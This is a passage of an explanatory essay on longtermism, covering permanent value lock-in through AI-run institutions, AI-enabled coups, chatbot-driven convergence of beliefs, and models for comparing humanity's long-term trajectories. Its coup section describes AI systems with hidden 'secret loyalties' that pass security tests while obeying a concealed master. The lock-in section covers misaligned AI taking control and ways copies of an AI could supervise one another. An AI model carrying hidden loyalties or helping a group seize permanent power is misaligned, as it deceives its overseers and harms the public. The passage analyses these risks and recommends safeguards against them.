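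Finally, the institution would have to defeat its enemies. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, nobody could bring it down by going on strike or deserting. Opponents would have to attack it, and it could watch for that. It could even assign one AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues put the 2022 price of renting enough computing power to match a human brain at about $10 an hour. That is $87,600 a year per person, or about $700 trillion for eight billion people, several times what the world economy produces annually. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. Another decade like that would bring the cost down to between $2 trillion and $117 trillion a year.

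They doubt that this much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons powerful enough to threaten it and from escaping into space to found a rival. It might not need to control what people say.

### Where could the argument fail?

Every step after storing information depends on *alignment*, the unsolved problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because the AI systems could be about as capable as people and need not be efficient. A government with no competitors could spend decades studying one system before relying on it. A government still racing its rivals doesn't have that long, and it may have to trust AI systems it doesn't understand in order to win.

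Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in control than life is to go on as before. The failure would prevent people from locking in their own values, but it would not keep the future open.

An AI system that starts out aligned might not stay that way, because it must learn to deal with a changing world, and learning might change its values as it changes people's. To guard against this, the institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested version, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and let many copies vote on important decisions. Voting removes random errors, as it does with corrupted digits. It works less well against a persuasive argument, because copies of the same mind will tend to find the same arguments convincing.

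Some aims also become unclear when circumstances change. If the founders wanted to preserve democracy and people later learned to copy themselves, the institution would have to decide whether someone who had made a million copies should have a million votes. A stored mind might give different answers depending on which arguments it heard first. Finnveden and colleagues suggest presenting the facts to many copies of the mind in different orders and letting them discuss the case. If they still disagreed, the institution could choose an option that was safe though not ideal, and stop its systems from considering the question in future.

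A very cautious institution could go further and stop all philosophy and technological progress, so that no new questions arose. This would make its values much more stable, but it might then be unable to leave the Earth in time. Like Caplan's closed dictatorship, it would also fall behind any rivals, so stagnation would be safe only if it already controlled the world.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with unchallenged military and economic power. Their main doubt about whether it could keep this power is computer security, because a hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with many. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, but they don't expect anyone to meet one for billions of years.

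Careful moral reflection could also limit lock-in. If it eventually leads everyone to the same values, only institutions that refuse to reflect could keep different ones.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storing information and resisting disruption, but less confident about keeping AI systems faithful to their aims. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years and gives up on progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and say this deserves a probability of at least 20%.

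These are engineering arguments, which list the ways something could break and offer a remedy for each. Nobody can be sure such a list is complete, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that theirs may not include every source of drift. Even a very rare fault matters over a million years. If a fault capable of destroying the institution occurred once every 100,000 years on average, the institution would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long.

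### From a coup to permanent power

Lock-in could begin without all this technology. MacAskill describes a process he calls *lock-in escape velocity*, in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure themselves for twenty more, then another forty, and so on.

Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in each of these periods. Their chance of surviving twenty periods is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

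Because each period is twice as long as the one before, twenty of them add up to more than ten million years. If every period instead lasted ten years, with a 10% chance of losing power in each, the rulers' chance of lasting even 1,270 years would be about 1 in 650,000. The result therefore depends on whether rulers can keep doubling how long they are secure without taking greater risks. Many dictators have survived for ten years, but none has managed many doublings. MacAskill argues that AI would make the later doublings possible.

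Someone would still have to take power first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, explain how a very small group, or even one person, might do so, including in an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who will obey. AI could change this in three ways:

- A head of state or general could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to one leader.
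- The head of an AI project could build systems with *secret loyalties*, such as military robots that pass every security test but obey a hidden master.
- A few officials or executives could keep the most powerful AI systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade people and attack computer networks.

Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to plot a coup. They recommend that AI companies check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several other parties, and that governments buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would be useful even if lock-in were impossible, because twenty years of rule after a coup would be bad enough to justify them.

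After a coup in one country, the plotters could control the world only if their country also had a decisive lead over all the others. MacAskill thinks rapid progress in AI could turn a small lead into a large one. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country or company with a temporary lead could claim the resources of the solar system. With perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, it could outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

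Power could also become fixed with nobody in overall control. Two countries might sign a treaty and have AI systems enforce it for ever. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to claim them might keep them indefinitely. Castles and later trenches gave defenders the advantage, but each time someone invented a better way to attack. MacAskill responds that inventions will eventually run out.

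He expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as a variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his own view, and he doesn't derive it from a model. Most of the lock-in mechanisms he describes rest on engineering arguments like Finnveden and colleagues' and on the historical observation that people with power usually try to keep it.

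### Could beliefs become fixed by accident?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots could lock in a population's beliefs without anyone intending it. A chatbot learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in them and express them again in the data used to train the next version.

In one mathematical model of lock-in, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the average depth of a lake. Each person repeatedly takes measurements, which contain random errors, and tells an AI adviser what they believe. The adviser combines the reports and announces the result. Each person treats this result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own report, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The adviser then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

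Let n be the number of people, a the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. The group locks in a false belief if

n × a × b > 1

The left-hand side is the factor that multiplies old confidence each time it passes from the people to the adviser and back. With 100 people and weights of 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so the repeated confidence fades and new measurements bring everyone closer to the truth. With weights of 0.11, it is 1.21, so confidence grows exponentially while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount of information. New evidence soon makes almost no difference, and everyone is certain of an answer that depends mostly on the earliest measurements.

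Qiu and colleagues prove only that the group will not settle on exactly the right number, so a belief that is "false" in this sense could still be very close to the truth, especially if many people took part in the early measurements. The model also assumes that nobody accounts for the double counting. A larger population is not necessarily in more danger, because people may give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions.

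Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both 100 people and a trusted authority with whom they discussed a political or social question. The authority could see what all 100 believed. The four questions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether a falling population is good for future generations. A larger model scored each person's view between 0 and 1. After many rounds, the views had clustered near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four questions.

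The simulated people received no new evidence from the world, and Qiu and colleagues had told them how far to trust the authority. One language model simulated everyone, so its biases may also have contributed to the agreement. The simulation shows that opinions can converge in this way under favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence about how real people would behave.

For real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They picked out the ideas in users' messages that concerned morality, politics or religion, and arranged all the ideas in a tree of categories. They then measured how far apart the ideas were. For two ideas, the score is

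diversity = 1 − log(T/s) / log(T)

T is the number of ideas in the whole tree, and s is the number in the smallest category that contains both ideas. If the tree holds a million ideas and two of them share a category of 1,000, their score is 0.5. Completely unrelated ideas score 1 and identical ones score 0.

If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a new model version, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one. The table gives the results for the main measure.

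| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity over the whole year | Fell | Rose |
| Trend when a new version arrived | Turned down at the one update tested | Turned down at both updates tested |

All of these results are statistically significant, but some other measures gave weaker or conflicting results for the last GPT-3.5 update. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, though only two of the results were significant.

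The downward turns are interesting because most other influences on users change gradually and would not suddenly change the trend on the day of an update. But a new version may also write differently or be better at certain tasks, and so change what people use it for, even if it has learned nothing from their opinions. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and want randomised experiments. The data also can't show whether a loss of diversity is permanent. A year of slightly narrower conversations is much less than lock-in, and people can still check facts or talk to each other.

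### Could protection against extinction cause lock-in?

Some measures against extinction would give a government the powers it needs for lock-in. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, the only reliable defence against a lone attacker may be to watch everyone. Huemer (2020), a philosopher, expects the same danger from lone attackers if technology keeps advancing, because almost every invention that increases people's power to do good also increases their power to do harm.

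A world government might also prevent nuclear war and respond to pandemics with one plan instead of nearly two hundred. *Singleton*, an online essay named after Bostrom's term for a world with a single highest decision-maker, accepts that this would help with most large existential risks. The exception is a stable tyranny with mass surveillance, which would itself be an existential risk. Caplan went further and warned that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could make a worse one more likely.

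According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, nobody could escape a bad world government by moving abroad. Emigration protects the people who leave and gives governments a reason to treat everyone else better. Under a world government, there would be no such pressure, and no foreign examples like those that Caplan thinks weakened the Soviet Union.

Suppose a worldwide surveillance agency would lower the risk of extinction this century from 3% to 1%. If a permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the agency is worth having only if it adds less than about two percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If life under the tyranny would still be half as valuable as a free future, the limit is about four points. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy gives a guess of "far less than 50%" for the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two, even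 with a world government in place. That could mean 1%, which would make the agency in this example worth having, or 20%, which would not.

Nobody has a good way to make that estimate more precise. The historical cases all involve single countries with neighbours, and the engineering arguments address what a tyranny could do once it existed, not how likely a world government is to become one.

A limited form of lock-in may give much of the protection with less of the danger. Finnveden and colleagues point out that any civilisation has to prevent its own destruction, so some control over the most dangerous weapons may be unavoidable whoever is in charge. They suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as elections or moral reflection. It could stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon but let voters replace its leaders and rewrite its other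 rules.

The AI systems that protect such an institution from rebels would also have to protect its elections from its leaders. If the leaders could secretly give those systems new orders, voters might not find out until they tried to vote the leaders out.

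## How do researchers compare humanity's long-term trajectories?

Researchers compare possible futures by looking at humanity's *trajectory*, the course of civilisation over the whole long term. A permanent dictatorship is clearly worse than a free society that lasts just as long, but it is harder to compare a short, happy future with a long, mediocre one, or to decide whether people should try to speed up progress or make it safer.

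Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, wanted to make trajectories a field of study in their own right. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum's co-authors included Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson. They described four types:

- *Status quo*: civilisation stays broadly as it is now into the distant future.
- *Catastrophe*: one or more events do civilisation serious harm.
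- *Technological transformation*: a radical new technology sends civilisation in a fundamentally different direction.
- *Astronomical*: civilisation spreads beyond the Earth.

Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, especially because of slow astronomical changes. They consider several trajectories of the other three types possible. If they are right, humanity will probably have to choose between different kinds of change, because it can't preserve its present way of life indefinitely.

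The types of trajectory are not ranked from best to worst. An astronomical trajectory could be the worst of all if a tyranny spread through the galaxy. A civilisation could also pass through several types, for instance by surviving a nuclear war, rebuilding, and then settling other planets.

### The area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, compares futures by drawing a curve that shows how much value humanity produces at each moment. The total value of the future is the area under the curve. If a is the average value per year and T is the number of years humanity has left, the total is

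V = a × T

This approach works with many views about what is valuable, as long as value occurs at particular times and can be added up. It doesn't work for someone who cares about the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, because nobody can calculate that average one year at a time. It also leaves out moral rules that don't concern value, such as a ban on killing innocent people. Ord gives happiness in a million years the same weight as happiness today.

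He then considers four simple ways to change the curve. An *advancement* brings everything forward by a fixed amount of time, while a *speed-up* makes everything happen faster from now on. A *gain* adds the same amount of value to every year, and an *enhancement* raises every year's value by the same percentage.

Suppose humanity has four centuries left, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and the next four would be worth 5, 6, 7 and 8 if humanity survived. The table shows what each change would do.

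| Change | Value of each century | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | |
| Advancement of a century, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 | +4 |
| Advancement of a century, end also comes a century sooner | 2, 3, 4 | 9 | −1 |
| Speed-up to twice the pace, same end date | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 | 18 | +8 |
| Speed-up to twice the pace, end also comes twice as fast | 1.5, 3.5 | 5 | −5 |
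| Gain of 0.5 a century | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 12 | +2 |
| Enhancement of 10% | 1.1, 2.2, 3.3, 4.4 | 11 | +1 |

Whether faster progress is good or bad depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. If an asteroid will destroy humanity on a fixed date, faster progress gives people more time at a high level before it arrives. But if humanity will die out because of something it invents, faster progress also brings that invention forward, and people only lose some of the time they had. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that this undermines the usual case for progress, because so little is known about how humanity will end. He recommends learning more about how progress affects the end date, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, such as defensive technology before weapons. He allows that an advancement might still do good if it let humanity skip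 some of the risk it would otherwise have faced.

For small changes, Ord's formulas show which features of the future matter. Let n be the value per year now and e the value per year at the end. With his notation simplified, and assuming a fixed end date, the differences in total value are roughly

advancement by d years: (e − n) × d

speed-up by a factor k: (e − a) × (1 − 1/k) × T

gain of g a year: g × T

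enhancement by a factor k: (k − 1) × a × T

The first formula doesn't contain T, so bringing progress forward by a year is worth the same whether humanity lasts for a million years or a billion, unless it reaches greater heights in the longer future. The value of a gain depends on how long the future is but not on how good it is, while the value of an enhancement depends on both.

Reducing existential risk in the near future works like an enhancement. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the near future, raising that chance to 81% multiplies the expected value of everything afterwards by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. Ord would value that as highly as making every future year 1.25% better.

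Advancing progress compares badly with reducing the risk of extinction, for much the same reason that Bostrom thought a delay in settling space was worth accepting if it made extinction less likely. If humanity's future lasts a million years and its average value is close to the difference between its final value and today's, advancing all progress by a year is worth only about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks that improvement would be much easier to achieve, since advancing all progress by a year might take as much extra work as everyone alive does in a year.

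### Would it have happened anyway?

The benefits of an action don't last if somebody else would soon have done the same thing. Ord points out that people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world. The first farmers in any one place therefore probably only made farming start earlier, even though farming itself greatly sped up history. The industrial revolution is a harder case because scholars disagree about whether it would have happened at all if it hadn't started as it did. Phonetic writing may have been a speed-up, since people seem to have invented the alphabet only once.

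Enhancements face the same difficulty. If people would abolish an injustice within fifty years anyway, abolishing it now improves only those fifty years. Ord thinks the best exceptions are making changes before a lock-in, such as improving values that then become fixed, and saving something irreplaceable, such as a species. Preventing extinction can more easily affect the whole future, because extinction is irreversible by definition.

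MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, built this test into a formula for the value of an event:

change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Researchers can use the significance, persistence and contingency framework to assess an event's effect on some feature of the world, such as a law that protects animals. Persistence is how long the feature lasts if the event happens. Contingency is the fraction of that time for which the event is responsible. Significance is the feature's average value per unit of time during the time for which the event is responsible.

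In their example, a feature would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event it would exist only in the second and third periods, but with the event it exists in all four. Persistence is therefore 4. Contingency is 1/2, since the event adds two of the four periods. Significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event adds. The result is

4.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 9

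Anyone could get the same answer by adding 1 and 8. The formula is more useful when nobody has a complete list of values and people must guess roughly at each factor. A person might be very unsure how much a law improves animals' lives but fairly confident that another government would have passed it within ten years.

In this version, significance depends partly on what would have happened anyway, which MacAskill and colleagues admit is untidy. In their alternative, significance is the average value over all four periods, 15/4 or 3.75. Contingency is the share of the total value that the event adds, 9/15 or 0.6. The product is still 9, but contingency becomes harder to estimate.

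They also warn against multiplying averages when the factors are uncertain. Suppose a reform is equally likely to last one century and add 1 unit of value, or to last 100 centuries and add 10 units in each. The average benefit is (1 + 1,000)/2, or 500.5 units. But multiplying the average duration of 50.5 centuries by the average value of 5.5 units per century gives only about 278. This figure is too low because the reform adds more value per century in the case where it lasts longer.

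Finally, the formula measures how much an event would matter but not how hard it would be to bring about, and a donor needs to know both.

### A longer future or a better one?

Researchers who work on extinction mainly try to make sure humanity has a future. In *Better Futures*, an essay series that Forethought published in 2025, William MacAskill argues that people should pay more attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives.

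The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Give the best achievable future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of what it could, the expected value is

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would be worth 0.1 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, an increase of 0.02. Making any surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, an increase of 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

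The 10% is a guess. One reason for such a low figure, even for a rich and peaceful world, is that a single lasting moral mistake could waste most of what a civilisation might achieve. A society could treat all its human citizens well and still cause enormous suffering to animals or conscious computer programs. Someone who doesn't think those minds matter, or who expects people to correct such mistakes, has reason to choose a higher figure.

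The size of the figure matters because there is more to gain from raising whichever number is lower. If s is the chance of survival and q is the quality of a surviving future, making survival certain adds q − sq, while perfecting quality adds s − sq. With 80% survival and 90% quality, making survival certain would add 0.18 and perfecting quality only 0.08. The argument therefore depends on humanity being more likely to survive than to use its future well.

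A bigger objection is that nobody can perfect either survival or quality, so what matters is how much people can improve each. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% adds 0.001 in the first example. Raising quality from 10% to 11% adds 0.008, eight times as much. But if the same work would add a full percentage point to survival and less than an eighth of a point to quality, working on survival is still better.

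The quality of the long-term future may be harder to change than humanity's chance of survival. People who want to prevent a pandemic mostly agree on what counts as success, and they can test vaccines and air filters. People who want to improve the values of a distant civilisation disagree about which values are best, and some will work against each other. They also have to show that their improvement wouldn't have happened anyway. But far fewer people have tried to improve the long-term future in this way, so some easy opportunities may remain. Good safeguards against an AI-enabled coup might improve both the chance of survival and the quality of the future.

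### Would civilisation recover from a collapse?

A collapse could affect the length of the future or its quality, depending on what the survivors do. Suppose civilisation could otherwise last 10,000 centuries at a steady level, and a nuclear war destroys it. If the survivors take ten centuries to rebuild, during which life has no net value, humanity loses 0.1% of its future. If they never rebuild and life stays that bad, it loses everything. With a 5% chance of never rebuilding, the expected loss is

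0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 10 = 509.5 centuries

About 98% of this comes from the possibility that civilisation never recovers, so the chance of recovery matters far more here than how long it takes.

Much of the evidence is historical. People invented farming repeatedly, which suggests that survivors of a catastrophe would take it up again, especially as they would start with domesticated crops and animals that the first farmers had to breed. There is less evidence about whether they would industrialise again, because the industrial revolution happened only once and then spread around the world.

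In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill is fairly optimistic about recovery after a collapse but worries about coal, because the first industrial economies used easily reached deposits and much of that coal is gone. Survivors might have to industrialise with wood, water power or deeper mines. They would also have advantages that eighteenth-century engineers lacked, including books, scrap metal and the knowledge that machines such as generators are possible. Nobody knows whether these advantages would make up for the lost coal. Past collapses, such as that of the western Roman Empire, left other societies intact, so they are a poor test of what would happen if every country collapsed together.

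Recovery from one collapse doesn't guarantee a long future. A civilisation with a 90% chance of recovering each time would have only about a 35% chance of recovering from ten collapses in a row. A rebuilt civilisation might also have better or worse values, so a collapse could change the quality of the rest of the future even after a full material recovery.

### What if later events undo the effects?

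All these calculations assume that an effect lasts. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2022) examines what happens if it doesn't. He imagines someone who can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries or on preventing existential catastrophe. He estimates that the health programme would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life, which he uses as his unit of value.

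Trying to prevent human extinction has lasting benefits only if humanity survives because of the attempt, goes on surviving, and would otherwise have stayed extinct. Tarsney calls anything that ends the difference made by the attempt an *exogenous nullifying event*. Some of these events are bad, such as a later war that kills everyone who was saved. Others are good, such as another intelligent species evolving on Earth or aliens settling this part of the galaxy. There would then be a civilisation here whether or not humanity had survived, so in his model saving humanity would no longer make a difference.

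If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). Tarsney counts only benefits more than 1,000 years from now. If humanity stays on Earth, his model is

expected value = p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Here p is how much the money raises the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years, v is the value of human life on Earth per year, and T is the longest that humanity could last, which he sets at 500 million years. Unless r, the rate of nullifying events, is extremely small, the formula is very close to pv/r, so halving r doubles the value of the spending.

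He deliberately sets p low by assuming that if everyone worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, they would raise humanity's chance of survival by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of all the work people will do in that time. p is 1% of that share, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. For v he uses six billion years of healthy life per year, or 600,000 units.

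In a second model, people start to settle other stars in 1,000 years and spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. As in Thorstad's case of cubic growth, the volume of the settled region grows with the cube of time:

expected value = p × ∫ (v + w × N(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up the value from every year in which civilisation could exist. N(t) is the number of stars settled by year t, and w is the yearly value of life around each one. The table gives the results of both models, scaled so that the health programme is worth 1.

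| Nullifying events per year | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

If humanity settles space, preventing catastrophe is better than the health programme when nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, they must happen less often than once every 83 million years.

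The first condition is plausible but not obviously true. Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk equals about 0.0018 a year, more than thirteen times the limit, so the risk would have to fall substantially within the next 1,000 years. As in Thorstad's model, the case for prevention depends on the future being much safer. The condition for staying on Earth is far harder to meet. Even the typical natural extinction rate for mammals is about 150 times too high, using the highest estimate in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' work, about 1 in 560,000 a year.

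But Tarsney's other assumptions are very cautious. If $1 million improved humanity's chance of survival by one in ten billion, and life on Earth eventually became 100 times as valuable per year, prevention would be the better use of the money even without space settlement, as long as nullifying events happened less than about 0.006 times a year. One published estimate implies that the money would be 1,000 times more effective than that. Tarsney's result therefore doesn't refute longtermism, though it shows that the possibility of a huge future isn't enough to establish it.

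### How much depends on unlikely futures?

Nobody knows the rate of nullifying events, so Tarsney argues that people should consider a range of rates instead of choosing one. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and gives a 1% chance to 1 in a million. If humanity settles space, the 1% chance of the lower rate is enough to make the spending worth about 470,000 times as much as the health programme, even though the spending would be almost worthless at the higher rate.

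The low rate dominates, as it did when Thorstad's critics averaged over Stern's and Ng's rates of extinction. Tarsney explains in the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023), that a long period without a nullifying event would be evidence that such events are rare. For someone unsure of the rate, the expected danger therefore falls each year, even if the true rate never changes.

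This makes longtermism look strong to anyone who only maximises expected value, but it raises the problem of fanaticism again. The calculation may depend on a small chance that civilisation is very stable, a small chance that it spreads through space, and a tiny chance that the money makes a difference. Tarsney also considers a future in which machines around each star run enough simulated minds to equal 10²⁵ happy human lives. An anonymous reviewer suggested the probability of this might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought that was overconfident, but acknowledged that such judgements are partly subjective.

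He has proposed his own rule for when people may ignore small probabilities, under which the choice between preventing catastrophe and funding public health is borderline. He thinks people should probably still choose prevention when it has the higher expected value, but he says other reasonable estimates could reverse this conclusion.

### Comparing effects that fade

Doubts about how long effects last matter less when researchers compare two long-term projects. In Ord's formulas, the length of the future cancels out of a comparison between an enhancement and a reduction in existential risk. If later events undo both at the same rate, shortening the future reduces the value of each by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change.

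Ord's preference for reducing existential risk over advancing progress also holds up fairly well if humanity's expected future is much shorter. If it shrank from a million years to 10,000, advancing progress by a year would be worth as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in 10,000, instead of one in a million. Advancing progress would then be worth a hundred times more relative to reducing risk, but it would still take a year's worth of extra work by everyone alive, which is a very large effort for that gain. Faster progress could also still bring humanity's end forward.

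The comparison between survival and quality is less secure because changes in quality can fade faster. A later extinction would end the benefits of better values, and people might also change their minds. A commenter in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, concluded from the model that existential risks other than extinction deserve slightly lower priority. A dictatorship, for instance, can fall, while extinction is permanent unless another civilisation replaces humanity.

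In the earlier example, one percentage point of quality was worth eight times as much as one point of survival, but that ranking could reverse if better values were lost much sooner than humanity went extinct. Suppose humanity stays on Earth and faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year, while improved values face an additional 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being lost. The benefits of survival would last 100,000 years on average and those of better values only about 990, so a point of survival would be worth about thirteen times as much as a point of quality. If an institution locked in the better values and removed that additional risk, quality would again be worth eight times as much.
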